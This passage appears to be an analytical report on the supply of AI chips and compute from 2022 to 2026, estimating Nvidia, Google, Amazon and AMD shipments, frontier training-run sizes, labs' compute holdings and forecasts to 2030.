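The model's Blackwell prices may also be too high. They average about $39,000 per GPU, and an average of $33,000 would give 3 million GPUs from the same revenue. A price of $33,000 is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200, but it is plausible if many buyers chose B200s in ordinary servers. HSBC's estimate for the GB200 superchip, without the rack, was $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. Some customers may also have bought the B100, a weaker and cheaper version, in which case the model's estimate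 of computing power would be more accurate than its estimate of the number of chips.

A lower average price is probably the larger part of the explanation. Prices will also complicate counts of 2026 sales. Memory has become much more expensive, and if Nvidia has passed that cost on to buyers, a model that uses 2025 prices will overcount the chips sold.

### Google's TPUs

Google does not publish how many TPUs it uses, but Broadcom, which supplies them, reports its revenue from AI semiconductors. Epoch AI estimates that 65–70% of that revenue comes from custom AI chips, based on statements by Broadcom's managers, and subtracts other customers' purchases. This leaves about $7–7.5 billion from Google in 2024 and about $12 billion in 2025.

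The price of each TPU comes from its production cost. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the logic dies, HBM, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's gross margin of about 60%. A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would therefore sell for:

$5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = $12,500

Two outside estimates of the v7's price, $12,000 and $13,000, are close to Epoch AI's median. A third is only $8,000, and at that price the same spending would have bought about 50% more chips than the median implies.

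Google's supply has grown quickly in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, which ended around the start of August, according to Epoch AI. They had about 2 million H100e of computing power, double the previous quarter's total. The number of chips rose 65%, so the average chip was about 20% faster. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the newer TPU 8i that quarter, which probably explains why the average chip had 2.5 H100e, more than the TPU v7's 2.3.

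Broadcom's reported revenue is consistent with this estimate. Its AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If custom chips still made up 65–70% of that, they brought in $10.9 billion to $11.7 billion. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, leaving a plausible $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion for other customers' chips. Broadcom expected its AI revenue to rise to $21.7 billion in the following quarter, though some of the increase will come from the first chip it makes for OpenAI.

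Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion in almost the same three months. If networking made up 16% of that revenue, as it did in the quarter ended October 2025, and GB300 prices had not changed, Nvidia sold about 4.3 million H100e. On these assumptions, Google received almost half as much computing power as all of Nvidia's customers together, up from a third in the third quarter of 2025.

SemiAnalysis reports that customers can now buy Google's TPU v7 outright as well as rent it, and that Anthropic committed to more than a million, about 400,000 of them as direct purchases. Estimates will have to treat these sales separately, because outside customers pay a different price than Google does.

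### Amazon's Trainium and AMD's chips

Amazon's chips are the hardest to count. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon said it had "1.4 million chips landed".

The mistake shows the risk of estimating a whole fleet from its largest sites. In a later model built from the same kind of evidence, Epoch AI estimated that two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It assumed that these sites had 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. The model's central estimate of the total was 1.9 million, with a range from 1.3 to 2.7 million. If the estimate for the two campuses is right, they actually held about three-quarters of the total. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, which equals about 0.94 million H100e. In February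 2026 it left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence, so its total for Amazon was probably somewhat low.

Epoch AI estimates AMD's chip sales from revenue, as it does for Nvidia. Its January data show AMD selling about 114,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, 20% fewer than a year earlier, but with 20% more computing power. Oracle planned to install the first 50,000 of AMD's next major chip, the MI450, from the third quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

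Adding up the January data to about October 2025, with Amazon's number corrected, gives these totals since 2022 for Nvidia and Google and since 2024 for the others:

| Designer | Computing power sold (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 66% |
| Google | 3.1 | 18% |
| AMD | 1.1 | 6% |
| Amazon | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.6 | 4% |

Google's share has probably risen since then, given how quickly its TPU shipments grew in 2026.

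### Why a new designer adds little supply

Google, Amazon and AMD compete with Nvidia not only for customers but also for TSMC's logic wafers and for CoWoS packaging and HBM, the bottlenecks of 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When OpenAI starts ordering its own chip from Broadcom, it also competes for this supply and doesn't increase it.

Total computing power can fall if a new chip uses scarce parts less efficiently. Trainium2 has about as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as an H100 but only two-thirds of its rated speed. If HBM supply is the limit, making Trainium2 chips instead of H100s reduces the total by a third.

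New designers help when they bring in another supplier, as Google and Amazon are doing with Intel's EMIB packaging. Competition also lowers the price of computing. SemiAnalysis found that the TPU v7 delivers up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. Lower prices let buyers get more chips for the same money, but only if factories can make them.

### The world total

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s (H100 equivalents, or H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The AI chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, about twice New York City's consumption according to The Decoder.

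The 15 million was a cautious figure even then, since the totals in the table above add up to about 17 million by October 2025. Applying Epoch AI's finding that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year gives a rough total for October 2026:

17 × 2.6 ≈ 44 million H100e

Nvidia's revenue supports an estimate of about this size. By the method used above, Nvidia sold roughly 17 million H100e in the 12 months to October 2026. Those sales alone would raise the total to about 34 million, and Google's TPUs would add another 6 or 7 million.

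These totals count shipments, so they include chips that do not yet have power and chips that have been retired. Retired chips add little to the totals because the stock more than doubles each year. Epoch AI leaves out several smaller suppliers, such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

### Why the estimated growth rate fell

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the amount of AI computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, it put that growth at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Neither figure measures growth in the total computing power in existence.

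Most of the difference comes from the starting date. Only January's estimate includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. From the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the growth rate in the January data is about 2.8 times a year, excluding Amazon's unreliable numbers. That is well within the uncertainty of such a short series, since even the longer series had a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019, so 2023 looks like the exception and the current rate looks closer to normal.

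Growth has clearly slowed since 2023, but it is uncertain whether it has kept slowing since 2024. The October data contain some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests they may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Vera Rubin revenue in the quarter ended July 2026.

Nvidia's latest results favour the lull. If networking stayed at 16% of its data center revenue and Blackwell prices did not change, its sales were:

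| Quarter ended | Computing power sold (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | about 4.3 |
| October 2026 | about 6 |

Sales grew at a rate of only about 2 times a year between October 2025 and July 2026, when nearly all the new chips were Blackwells. They then rose about 40% in one quarter, and Vera Rubin provided almost a third of the October 2026 total. Networking's share may have changed, but a gradual change would barely affect the comparison between the last two quarters. The 40% rise overstates the gain in training compute, though, because Rubin's advantage in training is much smaller than its rated 8-bit speed suggests.

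### More chips or better chips

Computing power can grow because companies sell more chips or because each chip is faster. The January data for Nvidia and Google, which together made up over 80% of the total, show that the balance changes from year to year:

| | Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.5x | 1.1x | 1.7x |
| Computing power per chip | 1.05x | 2.8x | 1.7x |
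| Total computing power | 2.6x | 3.1x | 2.8x |

In the first period, Nvidia sold more of the same Hopper chips. In the second, it switched to Blackwell and sold 3% fewer GPUs than a year earlier, but they had almost three times the computing power. Over the two years, the number of chips and their speed contributed about equally to the growth in computing power, much as they had in the largest clusters between 2019 and 2025.

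Blackwell GPUs are faster than Hopper GPUs partly because they are bigger, with two large dies instead of one. The number of dies Nvidia sold rose 80% in the second period, and each die was about 1.6 times as fast. The factories therefore had to process much more silicon even though the number of GPUs hardly changed.

Growth in the AI computing power bought each year came mostly from higher spending in 2024 and more from better performance per dollar in 2025. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars, was about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024, while performance per dollar improved by 23%. In 2025, spending rose 63% and performance per dollar rose 91%. Over the whole period, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%.

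That rate includes the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed in each number format by the number of bits and uses the highest result. Labs that train in 8-bit numbers gained less computing power than that rate implies.

### Measuring capacity for agents

H100e totals are a poor guide to how many AI agents the world's chips can run because they leave out memory and the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory, links between chips, and operations per second.

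By this measure, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If both figures describe the whole stock of chips, the new chips were much better at this work than the old ones. Suppose the stock a year earlier had 1 unit of computing power and 1 unit of inference capacity. Companies then added 1.6 units of computing power and 3.6 of inference capacity:

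3.6 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.3

Each H100e of new chips could therefore do about 2.3 times as much agent work as an H100e of older chips. GB300 racks are probably the main reason, since they have more memory and link 72 GPUs.

Direct measurements show differences in the same direction, but much larger ones. The independent tester Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while still answering fast enough. At 20 tokens per second for each agent, a GB300 rack ran 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the H200, according to Forkast. An AMD server with eight MI355X chips ran 3,551 per megawatt, although the MI355X and the GB300 have almost the same 8-bit speed and the same maximum power per chip.

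The 26-fold gap between the Nvidia and AMD systems overstates the difference in hardware, because Artificial Analysis set up the AMD server itself, without AMD's tuning. The index probably represents the whole stock better than this benchmark does, since GB200 racks already made up much of the stock a year earlier and many users run smaller models that gain less from a 72-GPU network. But the index rates hardware, and software can change how many agents a chip supports within months.

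## How new hardware reaches frontier training runs

Training any one frontier model takes up only a small part of the world's AI computing power. The amount depends on four numbers:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

A lab that runs 100,000 GB200 GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilization gets:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP

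These GPUs fill about 1,400 racks and draw about 210 megawatts of IT power. The table shows what the same number of GPUs could do with other settings:

| Run with 100,000 GPUs | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GB200, 16-bit, 100 days | 7.6 × 10^26 |
| GB200, 8-bit, 100 days | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| GB200, 8-bit, 150 days | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, 16-bit, 100 days | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, 8-bit, 100 days, from its rated speed | 5.3 × 10^27 |
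| Rubin, 8-bit, 100 days, from its MLPerf results | 2.1–2.9 × 10^27 |

The 8-bit rows are probably somewhat too high. Labs keep the most sensitive calculations in 16-bit numbers, and the time spent moving data doesn't halve when the arithmetic time does, so utilization usually falls. The last row multiplies the GB200's 8-bit result by Rubin's measured lead over the GB300, 1.4 to 1.9 times. At that pace, Rubin would achieve only 14–19% of its rated speed.

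Researchers can also calculate training compute without knowing anything about the chips, if the developer publishes the size of the model and its training data. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

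The GB200 cluster could do that in about five days, even in 16-bit arithmetic.

### The largest runs and how fast they grow

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected around 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

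The estimated growth rate of training compute is based mostly on older models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a growth trend of 4 to 5 times a year but notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is very likely larger than Grok 4. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The same article misreads a post by Jensen Huang and says that OpenAI used 100,000 racks. That many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

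If OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 GPUs for 100 days, in 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization, the run took about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4. On the 100-day assumption, the record for training compute grew only about 2.6 times a year in the 14 months between the two models. At 5 times a year, it would have reached 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would have taken the same cluster about seven months.

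Other estimates also suggest a slowdown. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a blog post, Vladimir Nesov calculates what each year's largest training clusters could do in three months at 40% utilization:

| Models released in | Assumed cluster | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 6 × 10^26 |
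| 2026 | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2 chips | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The total grows by a factor of about 4 a year from 2023 to 2026, but only 2.2 in the last year. These figures show what labs could have done, which may be more than they did. In Epoch AI's data, no model exceeded half of Nesov's 2024 figure until Grok 3. The 2023 figure relies on rumours about GPT-4.

Growth in the largest runs has probably slowed to between 2.5 and 4 times a year. A longer run, or a lot of extra training after the main run, could still put Astra on the old trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the amount of text only as "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges on the form, which is too broad to settle the question. For a model that uses 1 trillion parameters per token, 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and 160 trillion would take almost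 10^27.

When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates the training compute of models that score at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest ones known to have used over 10^25 FLOP. Benchmark scores become a poorer guide to compute as training methods improve, because a newer model can match an older one that used much more.

### How training can outgrow the supply of chips

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. Training runs have grown faster because the leading labs took a larger share of the chips, trained for longer and used fewer bits per number, none of which can continue indefinitely.

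Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been roughly quadrupling each year while the world's total roughly tripled, so its share was rising. If the two labs started with a combined share of 20% and it grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that for the quadrupling to continue, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

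A lab can also give more of its own chips to a single run. The 100,000 GB200s in the example equal about 253,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), or 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The largest runs could therefore grow somewhat even without new chips.

According to Epoch AI, longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If that third is measured on a logarithmic scale, fivefold annual growth would slow to about 2.9-fold (5^(2/3)) without further increases in training time.

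Runs will stop getting longer at some point because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a lab has to release its model on a fixed date and cannot change its chips or methods during the run. If each year of waiting makes a day of training *g* times as productive, the best length for the run is:

1 ÷ ln *g* years

That is about seven and a half months with *g* = 5 and about five months with *g* = 10. The limit is not exact, because labs can upgrade partway through a run. Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow the growth of training compute after 2027, unless labs build clusters faster or spread training over more of them.

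Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles a GB200's peak speed, but most frontier labs have probably already switched. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would double the GB200's peak speed again and triple the GB300's. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits.

### From the first rack to a finished model

The GB200 took more than a year to affect the models that people use. The dates below come from Lockwood, Nvidia and OpenAI.

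| Date | Event | Months since first rack |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Microsoft has its first GB200 rack running | 0 |
| Spring 2025 | Nvidia's partners ship racks in volume | about 7 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, trained on Hopper and GB200 | 14 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, trained on GB200 | 16 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, trained on over 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | 23 |

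OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) confirms that OpenAI designed GPT‑5.3‑Codex for GB200 NVL72 systems, trained it "with" them and served it on them. Nvidia says OpenAI trained it "entirely" on these racks, but OpenAI's wording leaves open whether the model builds on an earlier one whose first stage of training ran on Hopper chips. If it does, GPT-5.5 could be the first large OpenAI model trained on GB200s from the start. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* states that the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, which runs GB200 systems.

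GB200 racks were not available in volume for the first seven of the 16 months before GPT-5.3-Codex, while manufacturers dealt with leaks and bad connections. OpenAI and its cloud providers had the remaining nine months to assemble clusters, get the software working, and train and test the model. The GB300 may have needed about the same time. Nvidia began shipping it in mid-2025, and by spring 2026 OpenAI had trained and served GPT-5.5 on a mix of GB200 and GB300 racks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, claims it can navigate your messy prompts*. But OpenAI may have used the GB300s mainly to serve the model.

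Vera Rubin racks first shipped for revenue in August 2026. If the first models trained on them also appear nine months after the first shipments, they will arrive around May 2027, and runs on 100,000 or more Rubin GPUs will come later.

### How long a chip stays at the frontier

Old chips remain useful for frontier training long after their successors arrive. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI measured the time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. Epoch AI also gives a median of about two years for all notable models, which is probably the typical age of a chip when a model trained on it comes out. It cannot be the time until the last notable model, because every frontier model is also notable, so that time would be at least as long as the time until the last frontier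 model.

The H100 came out in 2022, so the median suggests that the last frontier model trained on it will appear in 2026. This is consistent with GPT-5.2, which still used Hopper chips in December 2025. The same calculation gives 2028 for the GB200. Blackwell could last longer because Rubin offers no more training per dollar than the GB300 in tests so far, and demand for both exceeds supply. But if power is a tighter limit than chip supply, labs may move training to Rubin sooner to free up electricity, at least if their software reaches a larger share of Rubin's rated speed.

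### Frontier models without the newest Nvidia chips

OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia, but its strongest competitors do not. Lockwood found that in March 2026 none of the three top-ranked models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, depended only on Nvidia hardware. Only four of the top ten did.

Google DeepMind mainly uses TPUs, so it almost certainly trained its newer Gemini models on them. Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and could have trained its late-2026 models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, on any of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, with a range from 35% to 70%. In 2026 Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has Nvidia GPUs equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

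Trainium2 has two-thirds of the H100's rated speed, and its computing power per watt is close to Hopper's. If Anthropic trained its leading models largely on these chips, as their share of its fleet suggests, it competed with Blackwell-trained models by using a larger number of slower chips.

### How much computing power each lab has

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five largest labs at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference. The figures for 2024 come from Epoch AI's documentation.

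| Lab | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | – | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | – | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five labs together had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models, open models, and the systems that choose posts and ads for social media users.

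The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported of those for 2025. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% less than the first estimate.

Anthropic's figure is less certain because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI's estimate could be biased because Anthropic is a rival, and it doesn't fit well with reported spending. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, measured by power, but spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and a burst of growth late in the year could explain this. The largest uncertainty for DeepMind is how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used about 46% of Google's working fleet, but anything from a third to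 two-thirds is plausible.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has been growing by a factor of 4 each year, compared with 3 for OpenAI. If an H100e cost $1.50 to $2 per hour, that quarter's spending would pay for about 2.3 to 3 million H100e, roughly 2 to 2.5 times as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

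### How the labs divide it

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, a larger share went to R&D, mostly for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

The final run is therefore small compared with what a lab has available. At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's fleet was about 870,000 H100e. Running at 35% of peak 8-bit speed for a year, these chips would perform:

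870,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP

A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would use only 8% of that. Experiments achieve lower utilization than large runs, so the true share may be higher, but OpenAI clearly had enough chips to train a much larger model than Astra. It probably didn't because much of its fleet was spread over many sites and researchers needed the rest.

Labs run experiments to find out which training recipe is worth scaling up. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says a lab wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to an expensive run. A failed 100-day run on 100,000 GPUs would waste 240 million GPU-hours, which would cost $720 million even at $3 per GPU-hour.

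Demand for chips to serve users is growing faster than demand for chips to train models. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3 to 4 times a year, while demand for tokens appears to be growing about 10 times a year, according to the June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Moving chips from training to inference earns a lab money immediately, which helps pay for later training runs, but it leaves fewer chips for the next run.

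### Why reinforcement learning suits large racks

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks such as programming problems. It has to generate this training data itself, often with many attempts per problem and thousands of tokens per attempt. Much of this stage of training therefore consists of inference.

Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so writing accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. But writing uses the chips much less efficiently because memory bandwidth holds it back. Suppose utilization is 5% during writing and 35% during learning. For each parameter and token, the relative times are:

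Writing: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40

Learning: 6 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 17

Generating text would take up 70% of the GPUs' time, and overall utilization would be only 14%. A cluster that spends half its time on reinforcement learning would do far fewer operations than the training formula gives at 35% utilization.

Racks with a lot of memory reduce this waste by working on more attempts at once. Nesov estimates that a compute-efficient model of 2026 has about 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Holding them would take eight H100 servers. One GB200 rack can hold them with about 8 terabytes left for the text of attempts in progress, and a GB300 rack has 15 terabytes left.

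The racks also allow larger models. A model becomes too slow if it is split across too many machines. For a target of 80 tokens per second, with half of the memory used for parameters, Nesov calculates a limit of about 1.3 trillion parameters on H100 servers and 27 trillion on GB200 racks. He estimates that labs had enough chips in 2024 to train models of about 4 trillion parameters, but could not have served them quickly. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had this problem because it was released in February 2025, before GB200 racks were widely available. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so this is an informed guess.

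### Do new chips set the pace?

Nvidia argues that each generation makes larger and better models possible. It reports that in a late-2025 round of MLPerf, GB200 racks trained the largest model 3 times as fast as Hopper, with nearly twice the performance per dollar, and GB300 racks were more than 4 times as fast. The GB300's lead over the GB200 is surprising because the two chips have the same 8-bit rating, and it probably comes partly from 4-bit arithmetic. With a threefold speedup, a lab with a fixed number of GPUs could train a model in a third of the time or do a run three times as large in the same time.

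Most of the growth in AI labs' computing power has come from buying more machines. OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its computing power grew about 17 times, so better chips contributed a factor of only 1.8 in two years. If OpenAI had used only H100s, its 1.9 gigawatts would have supported about 1.3 million H100e, a quarter less than it actually had. Higher spending made a larger difference than better chips. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and more than 20 times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

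Larger training runs have not guaranteed better models either. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI, owns the world's largest AI data center and rents part of it to Anthropic. A lab benefits most from computing power when it knows how to use it and has customers to pay for it.

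Better methods can contribute more than a new generation of chips. Nesov cites research in which a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token matches a dense model trained with 3 times the compute, and a model that uses a thirtieth matches one trained with 6 times the compute. By comparison, the GB200 is rated at 2.5 times the H100's performance. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by only about 30% a year over the long run, so most of the fall must come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins.

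Data could also become a limit. Nesov estimates that a compute-efficient model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP needs about 160 trillion tokens, and he assumes that about 200 trillion unique tokens exist. If he is right, much larger runs will have to repeat data and will gain less from each additional chip. The 200 trillion figure is a rough assumption, and labs may collect or generate more data.

Hardware and methods are hard to separate because some methods depend on the hardware. A model that uses only a thirtieth of its parameters at a time needs a lot of memory for the rest, and it runs well only on racks with many closely linked chips. Nvidia, Google (with its TPUs) and Amazon (with its Trainium chips) all supply such systems. Without such systems, labs might have found these methods but could not have used them in products at a reasonable speed.

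New chips seem to matter most when they remove a specific limit, as the GB200's large memory and fast links did for models too big for eight-GPU servers. The GB300 changed much less, yet models kept improving through 2026 as labs bought more racks and did more reinforcement learning. A few months' delay to Vera Rubin would probably slow frontier training only slightly, and less than a fall in spending would, because labs could buy more Blackwells instead and use better training methods on them.

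## Forecasts of compute to 2030 and how they have fared

Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 of AI computing power have mostly been too low. They underestimated how much money and electricity companies would put into data centers, and misjudged which inputs would run short.

### Three ways to forecast

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a past trend. This needs no model of the supply chain, and it includes many small improvements that nobody could have listed in advance. But the result depends on which years the forecaster chooses, and a past trend does not reflect limits that companies have not reached yet. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which extends current trends to the end of the decade, lists the most credible reasons they might not hold: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

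Another method is to estimate the future supply of each input, such as packaging or electricity, and treat the scarcest as the limit. This can reveal a constraint that the trend doesn't show, but it tends to leave out what companies do about a shortage once they notice it. In 2024, for example, TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year, from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 87,000 at the end of 2026. Analysts now expect it to reach about 100,000.

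Forecasters can also add up orders and spending plans. These are a good guide for about a year, because buyers have to commit long before delivery. They are less useful beyond that, because customers can cancel or order more than they need, and some of the spending goes toward equipment for later years. Google's capital spending for 2026, for example, includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

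Spending forecasts also go out of date quickly. The research firm IDC put investment in AI infrastructure at $318 billion in 2025 and forecast more than $1 trillion by 2029, according to Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. The five largest hyperscalers alone expect to spend $1.3 trillion on capital investment in 2027. Not all of that is for AI, but IDC's forecast looks too low unless IDC defines AI infrastructure much more narrowly.

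### Epoch AI's limits on a single training run

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, based on a separate estimate for each of four limits:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
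| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delay | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double their speed and runs to last 3 times as long:

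27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI expected US data centers to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. If one company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts, only slightly more than it would need. Epoch AI therefore expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips.

Latency limits training compute because a model's layers have to run one after another and each training step has to finish before the next begins. Larger batches reduce the number of steps only up to a point. The latency limit is far above 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so it hardly matters before 2030.

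Data may limit training sooner than the table suggests. The number of tokens a model needs grows roughly with the square root of compute, so Nesov's estimate for 2026 training runs implies about 2 quadrillion tokens for 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is within Epoch AI's range but ten times the amount of unique text that Nesov assumes exists, so labs would probably also need a lot of images and video.

### The leading system in 2030

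In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the growth of the largest AI systems between 2019 and early 2025. If that growth continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. It would perform 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations per second, about as many as 20 million H100s.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggested that companies could probably obtain the chips and money for the leading supercomputer it projected for 2030, partly because the Stargate project had already announced plans to spend $500 billion. It presented power as less certain, since the system would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no existing industrial site uses that much. A company might have to spread the system over several locations.

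### The AI 2027 compute forecast

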